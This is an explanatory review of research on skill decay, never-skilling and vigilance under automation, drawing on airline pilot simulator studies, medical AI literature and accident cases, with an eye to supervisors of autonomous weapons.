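# Skill decay and new skills under automation: the evidence from aviation and medicine, and what it predicts for weapon supervisors

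## What do skill loss and skill gain mean when a machine takes over a task?

Skill decay is the weakening of an ability that a person has stopped exercising. Automation can cause it by taking over the work that kept people in practice. Engineers and psychologists have studied the problem in chemical plants, aircraft and hospitals, and it now concerns armed forces as well. Some weapon systems can select or engage targets with a degree of autonomy. Soldiers have traditionally found a target, identified it and decided whether to fire. A weapon supervisor, the person who authorises, monitors or can stop such a system, does less of this work. Supervisors may lose the judgment that the older work exercised, but they may also learn a new kind of judgment.

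Airline pilots and doctors went through a comparable change before weapon supervisors did, and they repeat their work many thousands of times a year where researchers can observe it. A flight recorder logs how far an aircraft strayed from its intended path, and a hospital can count how often a doctor finds a precancerous growth. Aviation and medicine are therefore the obvious places to look for evidence, provided that "skill loss" and "skill gain" have fixed meanings.

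### Four ways in which skill changes

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Suppose an airline captain flew by hand for years and now engages the autopilot soon after every take-off. If her manual landings have become rougher, she has deskilled. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the machine was there from the start of training. A trainee who has only ever examined the bowel with software that marks suspicious tissue may never learn to spot a flat growth without that help.

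Upskilling is improvement in an existing skill that remains when the machine is off. The same software might point out growths that an experienced doctor tends to overlook, until he begins to see them without help. Reskilling is learning a different skill that the automated job requires, as when a pilot learns to program the flight computer and track what the autopilot will do next. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* makes the same distinction. In that study, every participant in the group responsible for delivering the technology raised the risk of over-reliance and deskilling, but nobody in any group mentioned upskilling or reskilling.

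Medical writers do not all use these words the same way. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) pairs deskilling with "upskilling inhibition", which is broader than never-skilling because it covers any lost opportunity to develop new or advanced skills. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol added the term mis-skilling for when clinicians learn faulty skills from incorrect machine output.

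Deskilling can describe a change in a job or in a person. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins by defining it as a reduction in the skill level that a task requires, which is a change in the job. Natali and colleagues trace that usage to Harry Braverman's 1974 work on how industry broke skilled work into standardised pieces. A person can also lose a skill they once had, and either change can happen without the other. An airline pilot whose job demands little hand-flying may keep the skill by flying gliders at weekends. Another pilot may lose it even though the job still demands it, without warning, once in several years. The second case is the dangerous one, and this personal loss of skill is the sense of deskilling that matters for anyone who must step in when a machine fails.

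Gaining new skills (reskilling) does not undo the loss of old ones (deskilling). Natali and colleagues describe doctors moving from making diagnoses themselves to validating a machine's recommendations. A doctor may become very good at this checking, but that is little evidence of whether she could still make the diagnosis without the machine.

### Hand-eye skill, cognitive skill and moral judgment

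What a person loses also depends on the kind of skill the machine has replaced. Hand-eye skill is the fine control of movement in response to what one sees. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed its loss in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with process plants, such as those that produce chemicals or power in a continuous flow, but takes some examples from flight decks. Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly from one output level to another with few control actions, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. An operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may therefore handle it like a novice when he takes over. He will also struggle to tell whether a swing in the output comes from a fault in the plant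 or from moving a control too far.

Cognitive skill covers keeping track of a situation, diagnosing what has gone wrong and deciding what to do about it. Part of it is long-term knowledge, which people retrieve easily when they use it often. Bainbridge held that operators build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The rest is a constantly updated mental picture of the current state of the process, which she called working storage. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture.

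A supervisor who takes over badly may have lost skill, or may not yet understand the situation. The two are easy to confuse, because even a highly skilled pilot lacks that understanding when she has to take the controls without warning. Practice helps with lost skill, but understanding the situation takes time and better information.

Either kind of loss is probably limited to the task the machine takes over. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills, which people learn for particular tasks, from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Years of research on brain training have found that practice makes people better at the exercise but barely improves the underlying ability. Cash and colleagues infer that people who hand a task to a machine may likewise lose their skill at that task but keep the rest of their mental abilities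 largely intact. Their evidence comes from a neighbouring field, and they leave open what decades of reliance, or reliance from early childhood, might do.

Judgment about what ought to be done differs from both kinds of skill. A surgeon who knows how to operate on a frail patient must still decide whether to do so, and an officer who has correctly identified a target must still decide whether the likely harm to civilians rules out the attack. Moral deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to judge and act well in such matters. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) argues that soldiers could suffer it as weapons become more autonomous. Flight recorders and detection rates don't measure moral judgment, so the measurements of pilots and doctors bear on it only indirectly.

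### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's ironies

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. An airline pilot does this for most of a flight. She enters a route and an altitude, the autopilot steers, and she takes over if something goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that this arrangement undermines itself. Designers automate what they can, often because they think the human operator is unreliable, and then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. This creates two problems for the operator.

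Operators lose practice when a machine takes over a task. They normally step in when the process is already going wrong, so they need more skill than average just when disuse has left them with less. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to watch over an automated plant had run it by hand. The system was "riding on their skills", which later recruits could not be expected to have. Medical writers would much later call this never-skilling. A very reliable system may need the greatest spending on training, because it seldom gives its operators anything to do. Some operators seem to have sensed the danger. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the staff otherwise switched the process to manual.

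The other problem is that people are bad at watching. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, to claim that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer pay effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens. Alarms can alert operators, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

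Even an operator who never tired could not check a computer's reasoning as it happens if the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. But the computer was usually installed because human judgment was not good enough, so it is unclear why the human verdict should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

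Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. It makes predictions that others could test, and it shows why the two problems need separate treatment, because regular practice might maintain pilots' manual skills and still leave them as bored as anyone else in the fourth hour of a quiet flight.

### Three measures of performance

People discussing automation and skill most often go wrong by confusing three measures of performance. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the automation on. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does it with the automation off. The third measure is how well the person does it when the automation is on but wrong.

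A doctor who knows that the software is off knows that she must rely on her own judgment. When the software is on but wrong, it may give her a plausible false answer, or give no warning and so lead her to think nothing is wrong. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag. Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, an empirical study of prescribing software found that clinicians abandoned correct initial judgments in about 5% of cases when the software gave them wrong advice. Those clinicians had not lost the skill, since they had just used it to reach the right answer.

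An invented example shows how the three measures can diverge. A radiologist reads a set of chest X-rays in which 100 patients have a small tumour. Her hospital then installs software that marks suspicious spots, and she works with it every day for a year. The software catches 85 of the 100 tumours in a set like this. The example ignores false alarms.

| Test (invented figures) | Tumours found |
|---|---|
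| Before the software arrives, reading alone | 80 of 100 |
| One year later, software on | 90 of 100 |
| One year later, software off | 72 of 100 |
| One year later, software on, only the tumours it missed | 5 of 15 |

A manager who looks only at daily results sees a rise from 80 to 90, while the radiologist's own ability has dropped from 80 to 72. In the last row, she finds only a third of the 15 tumours that the software overlooks, though she finds 72% of tumours when she reads alone. Those 15 may be harder to see, which a researcher could check by having her read the same images with the software off. If she finds most of them then, the shortfall comes mostly from not looking rather than from lost skill.

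The example does not show that the hospital made a mistake. If the software works on a share *p* of days, she finds on average 90*p* + 72(1 − *p*) tumours in every 100, which exceeds the original 80 whenever *p* is above 8/18, or about 44%. Patients therefore gain overall even if the software breaks down every third day. This calculation assumes that breakdowns fall at random, but Bainbridge argued that people have to take over when conditions are abnormal. In that case, the unassisted detection rate matters more than the share of days without software suggests.

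People do not always perform better with a machine's help. Bainbridge cited a 1980 report by Ephrath in which results were worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

A real experiment in schools showed the same pattern as the invented one. Cash and colleagues describe work by Bastani and others, published in 2025, in which high school students learned a new mathematical concept. Students with an AI tool that let them hand over the practice problems entirely did better on those problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. A third group used an AI tutor that probed their knowledge without giving out answers, and they did no worse on the unaided test than the students without AI. Because the concept was new to everyone, the harm to the students who handed over their practice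 problems was a failure to learn, closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The tutor group's results suggest that the harm depended on how much of the thinking the tool took over.

### What a study needs to show decay

To show that automation has caused a skill to decay, a study needs a baseline, a comparison group and a test with the machine off.

The baseline is a measurement of the same people before automation. Without one, a gap between pilots who often fly by hand and pilots who seldom do may have nothing to do with decay, because good hand-flyers may choose to fly by hand more often. Never-skilling is an exception because beginners have no earlier skill to measure. Evidence for it depends entirely on a comparison group, as in the mathematics experiment.

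A comparison group consists of similar people who did the same work over the same period without the machine. Hospital results change for many reasons, such as older patients, a busier department or new staff. Without a comparison group, a before-and-after study cannot separate these changes from the effect of the software. This is the main weakness of a much-discussed Polish study of doctors who performed colonoscopies, because all of them received the AI tool.

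The test with the machine off has to use cases as hard as those in the baseline. If doctors save the software for difficult patients, the unaided cases will be the easy ones and will hide a decline. Comparing doctors who use the software with doctors who do not, on a single day, measures only how much the software helps. Cash and colleagues list among the open questions how years of reliance differ from months, whether perceptual, motor and cognitive skills decay in the same way, and how far a person's skill before the AI arrived protects against loss. A three-month study of experts is therefore weak evidence about a thirty-year career, or about people who were never experts.

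Few publications on AI and medical skill come near this standard. Natali and colleagues searched three databases for articles on deskilling through AI in medicine and ended with 22. Six were interview studies of people's attitudes and beliefs, and the other sixteen were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Their search terms required "deskilling" or a close synonym, so they could have missed experiments that measured the same thing under another name. Still, they concluded that systematic evidence was lacking on how, when and for whom AI erodes clinical skill, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly repeated that conclusion in February 2026. Interviews cannot fill this gap, because doctors cannot report a loss they have not noticed. Natali and colleagues describe the decline as gradual and often imperceptible. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*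 (2024), Macnamara, Berber and colleagues raise the possibility that it happens without the performers' awareness.

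## Do airline pilots lose the ability to fly by hand?

Research on how pilots forget began with people who had stopped flying altogether. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, giving one twice as much training as the other, and retested both after four months without practice. Both groups still controlled the aircraft nearly as well as before, with a few measurable declines that were too small to matter in operation. Their memory for procedures, the steps a pilot has to carry out in the right order, declined enough to matter.

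Sitterley and Berge (1972), who worked for Boeing under a NASA contract, found something similar with a simulated space launch. People's performance of procedures was unacceptable after one month. They kept acceptable control of the vehicle for two months, then got worse quickly, by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.1 depending on the measure. Hand-eye skill outlasted procedural skill in both experiments, but in the second it lasted only two months.

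American rules still reflect the early findings, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly solo in clear weather, but after six months without flying, a pilot may not fly on instruments alone, which takes more thought.

An airline pilot's situation is different because she never stops flying. She spends hundreds of hours a year supervising the autopilot. She may switch it off now and then, if her airline allows it, and she is supposed to check the computers' work. Casner and colleagues reasoned that pilots who follow the computers closely might keep their mental skills in practice, while pilots who "set it and forget it" might lose them.

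### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average. Each did all the flying for about five hours, with a lunch break. A second pilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out tasks on request but never pointed out a mistake. Most of the pilots being tested had never flown to Memphis, the airport in the simulation.

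The researchers tested hand-eye skill by having pilots fly a programmed route with three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew and the autothrottle set the engine power. At the middle level, pilots moved the controls but kept the autothrottle and the flight director, a cockpit display that shows which control inputs to make. At the lowest level, they had neither and worked out their inputs from the basic instruments, which pilots call raw-data flying. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

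Pilots made few serious errors at any level of automation. During the descent towards the airport, they missed 4 of 48 speed assignments on full automation, 11 of 48 with the flight director and 7 of 48 on raw data, differences that were not statistically significant. On the approach to the runway, pilots with a flight director made no errors and those on raw data made six. One pilot on raw data drifted off the landing path, but he noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

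The exception was the missed approach, the climb away from the runway after an abandoned landing. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments at one level of automation and 2 of 32 at the other, but Casner and colleagues contradict themselves about which was which. Their text gives the higher rate for pilots who had the flight director and autothrottle, while their table lists the 12 errors under raw data. The arrival results give the text some support, because pilots also made more speed errors there with the autothrottle on. The table fits better with Casner and colleagues' explanation that this hectic phase overwhelmed the pilots' scanning of their instruments, since a flight director takes over much of that scanning. If the table is right, pilots flying on raw data missed more than a third of their speeds in the busiest part of the flight, and the conclusion that their hand-flying was "mostly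 intact" is too generous.

Even a moderately good result is surprising, given how the pilots described their practice. All 16 had flown a great deal on raw data in early training. Eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, but kept the flight director on. Only two at least sometimes switched everything off.

### Knowing where the aircraft is

For the second test, Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg by itself. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, tuning each beacon, setting the course and working out when to take each next step. All 16 had learned this method thoroughly but no longer practised it.

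| Task without the flight computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Keep to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for giving up the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after giving up the landing | 6 of 16 |

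Only one of the 16 pilots made none of these errors. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart and said it aloud but then failed to descend to it, and the average altitude error was 4,686 feet. The four who did not set the final course flew at least two nautical miles east of the point where they should have abandoned the landing.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots could tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they didn't look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. On an ordinary flight, the flight computer does this work and shows the result on a map.

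### When the instruments are wrong

Both of those tests measured unassisted performance. The last test came closer to measuring how pilots perform when their equipment misleads them. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that alerts a crew to instrument failures, then introduced three faults. They made the pilot's altimeter lag and his heading indicator point the wrong way, while the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators stayed correct. They then blocked the system that measures outside air pressure, which made every airspeed reading false.

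| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Flew into trouble | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 left their altitude | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 left their heading | 9 of 16 |
| All airspeeds false | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 reached the stall warning | 15 of 16 |

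Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many then did too little about it. All five who did not look at another altimeter left their assigned altitude. In all, 12 pilots left it, and they did so by following the faulty instrument and ignoring the flight director, so they trusted the instrument in front of them too much, not the automation. The heading fault was the hardest to diagnose, although *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), a summary in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, calls it the easiest.

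The airspeed fault was the most dangerous. An aircraft that flies too slowly can stall, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift to hold it up. The 747 warns of this by shaking the control column. Since every airspeed indicator in the cockpit was wrong, one warning is weak evidence of lost skill, but repeated warnings are better evidence. Eight pilots had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, while the other eight had between 4 and 13. Fourteen of the 16 correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power.

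Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's refresher training, but they did no better than the other pilots on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines have pilots rehearse a few familiar failures and teach no general method for handling unfamiliar ones.

### Wandering minds, and what 16 pilots cannot show

Roughly every two minutes an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally, or something else. In the hand-flying test, pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with full automation, 11.7% with the flight director and 6.9% on raw data. This mind-wandering had no detectable effect on how accurately they flew by hand. In the navigation test, pilots whose thoughts drifted more made more errors (correlation 0.56). Pilots whose thoughts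 drifted more across the whole session also had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (correlation 0.76).

Casner and colleagues take this as support for the idea that pilots lose their mental skills when they stop following the automation. But they observed the pilots' wandering thoughts for only an afternoon, and assume these reflect a habit that goes back years. Alternatively, pilots who are weaker at navigation may find it harder to keep their minds on it. The sample of 16 is also very small for a correlation, so the 95% confidence interval around the measured 0.56 is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.8.

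The study also has no baseline. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots on beacon navigation when they used it every day, so any decline is inferred from what they remembered of their training. The study didn't test pilots who still navigate by beacon, and they might also make mistakes at an unfamiliar airport beside a silent colleague. The 16 were volunteers, and confident pilots may be more willing to be marked for five hours. The best evidence that the skill had decayed is the pattern of errors. The pilots failed at the mental work that the flight computer had been doing for them but could still operate the radio equipment, which they had practised just as little.

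Some later writers have drawn a rate of decline from these results, although Casner and colleagues did not measure change over time. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that they found a loss of about 30% in cognitive skill over four months without practice. The 30% appears to be their estimate of how much of the variation between pilots was associated with mind-wandering, and the four months is the interval in Mengelkoch's experiment. Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, uses the figure to calculate how often pilots need training. His formula would put a pilot below 80% of their original skill after about two and a half months, but no measurement supports that estimate.

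### Why studies of fine control disagree

Other researchers have found more decay in hand-flying than Casner and colleagues did. In 2010, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues had airline pilots hand-fly a simulated landing with one engine failed and a changing crosswind. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues summarise the result in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, writing that recent hand-flying mattered more to performance than total career hours.

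The largest of these studies, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots land by hand on raw data, following the radio beams that mark the path down to a runway. It grouped the pilots by rank and by whether they flew short or long routes, then measured how far each strayed from the beams. Long-haul pilots strayed further, and type of route predicted performance better than anything else. Recent practice also predicted it better than total experience or time since flight school did. Short-haul pilots in the study made 16 or 17 landings a month, while long-haul crews make only a few flights a month.

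Choosing the pilots at random avoids the problem with volunteers, but chance did not decide who flew long-haul, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul ones in age and in the aircraft they fly. The comparison also doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, which claims that automation "erodes" fine motor skill, because short-haul crews use autopilots too. The clearest difference between the groups is how often they land, so the study is good evidence that hand-flying skill fades when pilots seldom use it, but weaker evidence about how much of that decline is due to the autopilot.

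Haslbeck and Hörmann disagree with Casner and colleagues partly because the two teams counted different things. Casner's team recorded an error only when a pilot strayed far enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hörmann recorded every deviation, however small. A pilot can fly less smoothly than he once did and still stay within 10 knots of his assigned speed. Casner and colleagues make much the same point when they compare their results with Ebbatson's and describe the deficiencies in both as "rustiness".

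The choice of pilots explains more of it. The 747 is a long-haul aircraft, so Casner's 16 pilots probably resembled the weaker group in the German study, and there was no short-haul group to compare them with. Casner and colleagues also found that recent practice made no significant difference to hand-flying on the arrival and approach, but only two of their pilots ever practised on raw data, so they could hardly have detected a benefit.

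Pilots also differ in technique. Haslbeck and Hörmann's follow-up study, *Stirring the Pot*, compared how pilots moved the sidestick, the small lever that steers an Airbus. Those who mostly moved it along one axis at a time stayed closer to the ideal path. If good control depends partly on habits like this, instructors could teach them directly as well as prescribing more hours.

The most discouraging result comes from a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, including a take-off, a landing approach and an engine failure during take-off. They had no autothrottle, flight director or map display and no briefing beforehand. Their performance on all five manoeuvres fell below the standard for an American airline transport pilot's licence, although they believed they had kept a high degree of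 skill. This standard is a more useful benchmark than a comparison between groups, because everyone who holds the licence must once have met it. But the pilots flew without the preparation that a licence candidate would have had. Their confidence is worrying in any case, because pilots who think they have kept their skills have little reason to practise.

The studies suggest that pilots who learned hand-eye skills well keep enough of them to fly by hand in ordinary conditions. However, they fly less precisely when they rarely practise, and may struggle when a great deal happens at once. Evidence points to more serious loss in navigation and diagnosis, but it comes from far fewer pilots.

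### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, found in its July 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The false readings made the autopilot and automatic control of engine power disconnect while the aircraft was cruising at night. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and he kept the nose up for most of the fall. It hit the sea a little under four and a half minutes after the disconnection. According to the investigators, the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

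The accident shows that a qualified crew can lose a flyable aircraft within minutes when the automation disconnects without warning. The crew showed both kinds of failure seen in the simulator studies. The co-pilot's first control movements were too large for that height, which is a failure of hand-eye skill, and the crew then failed to diagnose what was happening.

The crash is much weaker evidence that these pilots had lost a skill. The BEA found that the two co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so never-skilling describes the case better than deskilling does. The stall warning also made the diagnosis harder. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings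 in the same family of aircraft and landed safely, and we cannot tell from one crash how many crews would have failed.

Accident statistics do not answer the question either. Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which an airliner's crew lost control in flight. The reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's condition or wrong control inputs. This category combines the two skills that the simulator studies try to separate. Leonidov also concedes that the effect of eroded skill on accident rates is hard to isolate.

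### What regulators and airlines ask for now

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees airlines in the United States. Its current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), is not legally binding. It makes every pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, and advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand-flying on ordinary flights so that pilots stay proficient.

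European guidance is newer and more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to handle the aircraft. It encourages airlines to include hand-flying in their training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. EASA notes that its American counterpart suggests extensive hand-flying in normal operations, but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it, considering weather, traffic and workload. These recommendations are also voluntary, and the agency judged that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height.

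Binding rules do cover regular tests. Leonidov describes yearly proficiency checks on both sides of the Atlantic, but says no rule requires pilots to practise hand-flying more often. He adds that the checks include only brief stretches of hand-flying and seldom assess it separately. A pilot could therefore pass every year while hardly flying by hand in between.

The most recent figures on airline practice come from a trade article, Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Sunjoo Advani, who heads the company International Development of Technology, surveyed training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Thirty per cent admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. All the European respondents said their pilots practise hand flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights, which is hard to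 reconcile with EASA's account of airlines that insist on full automation. Advani doubted some of the answers. A survey this small, in which managers report on their own airlines, is weak evidence of pilots' actual skill.

Advani also described flight data from one airline outside Europe. After switching off the autopilot on approach, 25 to 30% of its pilots used the rudder heavily, a sign of poor technique even though the landings did not necessarily count as bad. The data include no baseline from earlier years.

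Respondents' comments help explain why pilots practise so little. Some airlines forbid or discourage hand-flying with passengers on board. Where airlines allow it, pilots fear that a small deviation will show up in the flight data the airline monitors, and that managers will see them as "the bad guys". EASA recommends this kind of monitoring to balance the benefits and drawbacks of hand-flying. Unless an airline treats deviations during practice as normal, the monitoring may discourage pilots from practising.

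One respondent observed that inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result about hand-eye skill assumed thorough early training and might not hold if airlines and flying schools reduced it. All 16 of their pilots had learned to fly on raw data, so the study provides no evidence about pilots who learned with the automation on. Repeating the study with such pilots early in their careers and again ten years later would show how much skill they acquired and how much they kept.

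## Can pilots keep watch over automation that rarely fails?

A pilot who flies well by hand can still crash if she doesn't notice that she needs to take over. Airlines treat watching the automation as a job of its own. The "pilot flying" works the controls or sets the autopilot, while the "pilot monitoring" follows the instruments, answers the radio and reads out checklists.

In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were trying to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on. Its bulb had burned out. While they were occupied with the light, they did not notice the aircraft descending, and it crashed into the Florida Everglades. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) describes how airlines then made one pilot responsible for keeping watch and had that pilot call out altitudes. Accidents of this kind continued. In 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco after slowing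 to an unsafe speed on its approach, and none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the falling airspeed on the simple instrument in front of them.

### Why people stop looking

Psychologists have run thousands of vigilance experiments of the kind Bainbridge drew on. In these experiments, most of the decline in performance usually comes within the first 15 minutes. Many researchers think performance declines because sustained watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an undemanding task.

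Having little to do seems in itself to make people worse at monitoring. *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions*, a conference abstract, describes a task in which people must stop dots from drifting into an obstacle. People who had to deflect half of the dots themselves kept up their performance. When the computer deflected most dots and left people only 6%, performance dropped sharply over time.

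Other psychologists see the lapse as a choice. They argue that people learn how often a task is likely to need them and spend the rest of their attention on something more useful. The pull to look elsewhere can be strong. Suppose a pilot monitors a system that fails, on average, once in every 10,000 checks. Because failures occur at random, she has about a 37% chance (0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times) of making 10,000 checks without finding one. If each check takes two seconds, she spends an average of about five and a half hours checking for each failure.

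That is little effort to prevent a crash, so her airline wants her to make every check. But in her experience checking achieves nothing, and having a second pilot weakens her incentive further. If he catches nine failures out of ten, only one in 100,000 of her checks makes a difference, and he can reason the same way about her. The crew of an air-defence system that is almost always right would have the same weak incentive to check.

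A more reliable system can let fewer failures past a pilot even if she checks it less. Suppose the system fails on a share *p* of occasions and she catches a share *d* of the failures, so failures get past her on a share *p*(1 − *d*) of occasions. If engineers cut the failure rate to *p*/10 and she stops checking altogether, more failures will get past her than before only if she used to catch more than nine in ten. The calculation leaves out how bad each failure is, and an unexpected failure may be harder to recover from.

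### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how automation complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Each person steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and the person had to catch those the routine missed. The routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low throughout for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

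After about 20 minutes with the automation, people were substantially worse at detecting its failures when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing. The constant condition included both reliable and unreliable automation, so constancy may have made people less watchful as much as a good record did. Changing reliability perhaps gave them a reason to keep checking how good the automation was.

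In another version of the experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. So they were able to see the failures, but missed them when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. This fits the idea that complacency is a decision, perhaps an unconscious one, about where to look. It fits less well with the laboratory account in which people tire of watching, since those who only monitored should have tired fastest.

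Parasuraman and colleagues could measure detection within half an hour only because their automated routine failed far more often than an airliner's autopilot does. If people grew careless with automation that failed repeatedly, pilots who may go years without seeing a serious failure are likely to be even more careless, although the experiment cannot show by how much.

### What pilots think about

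Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in flight*, asked what pilots do with the attention that automation frees. Casner, a NASA psychologist, also worked on the study of retained flying skills. He and Schooler had 18 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a descent towards New York's Kennedy airport in a simulator. The pilots had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They chose, as they would on an ordinary flight, whether to let the flight computer plan and manage the descent or to work out for themselves when to start down and set each altitude and speed on a panel.

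An experimenter asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about, with the same three possible answers as in the hand-flying study. Planning ahead counted as thinking about the flight, and thinking about dinner counted as unrelated. The 18 pilots gave eight answers each, 144 in total.

| Situation when the experimenter asked | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
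|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot managing the descent | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Computer managing the descent | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing the required altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting it | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| A pilot's hands on the automation controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The top two rows support the usual case for automation. When the computer managed the descent, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the flight as a whole. They were no more likely to think about things unrelated to the flight. Under either kind of automation, their minds wandered when things were going well, and most of all when nobody was touching the controls.

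The pilots chose their own level of automation and mostly chose the higher one, so the comparison between levels includes only 24 answers for the lower one. Pilots may also have understated how much their minds wandered. Casner and Schooler did not test whether pilots who reported planning ahead knew more about their situation, because questions about it might have revealed the purpose of the study. They expected pilots' minds to wander more on real long-haul flights, since the pilots in the study knew they were being assessed on a short and unusually demanding stretch of flying.

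### Missed callouts

The 2015 study measured monitoring directly. Its data come from the same 16 pilots, on the same day in the simulator, as the hand-flying study, so they are not an independent group. Each pilot monitored two arrivals and one approach, lasting 16.5 minutes on average, while a colleague working with the researchers flew. The monitoring pilot had to announce each assigned altitude as the aircraft descended to it, a routine duty on every flight.

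The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%. Only one of the 16 pilots missed none. They did no worse at the end of a flight than at the beginning, although the flights were long enough for the decline usually seen in laboratory studies to appear. Other duties interrupted their monitoring, so they seldom watched the instruments for more than a few minutes at a time.

Those duties also interfered with callouts. Pilots made 82% of callouts (93 of 113) when they were free, but 42% (11 of 26) when they were talking or working the equipment. If they had missed callouts at the same rate when busy as when free, they would have missed about 5 of those 26 instead of 15. Interruption therefore probably accounts for about ten of the 35 misses.

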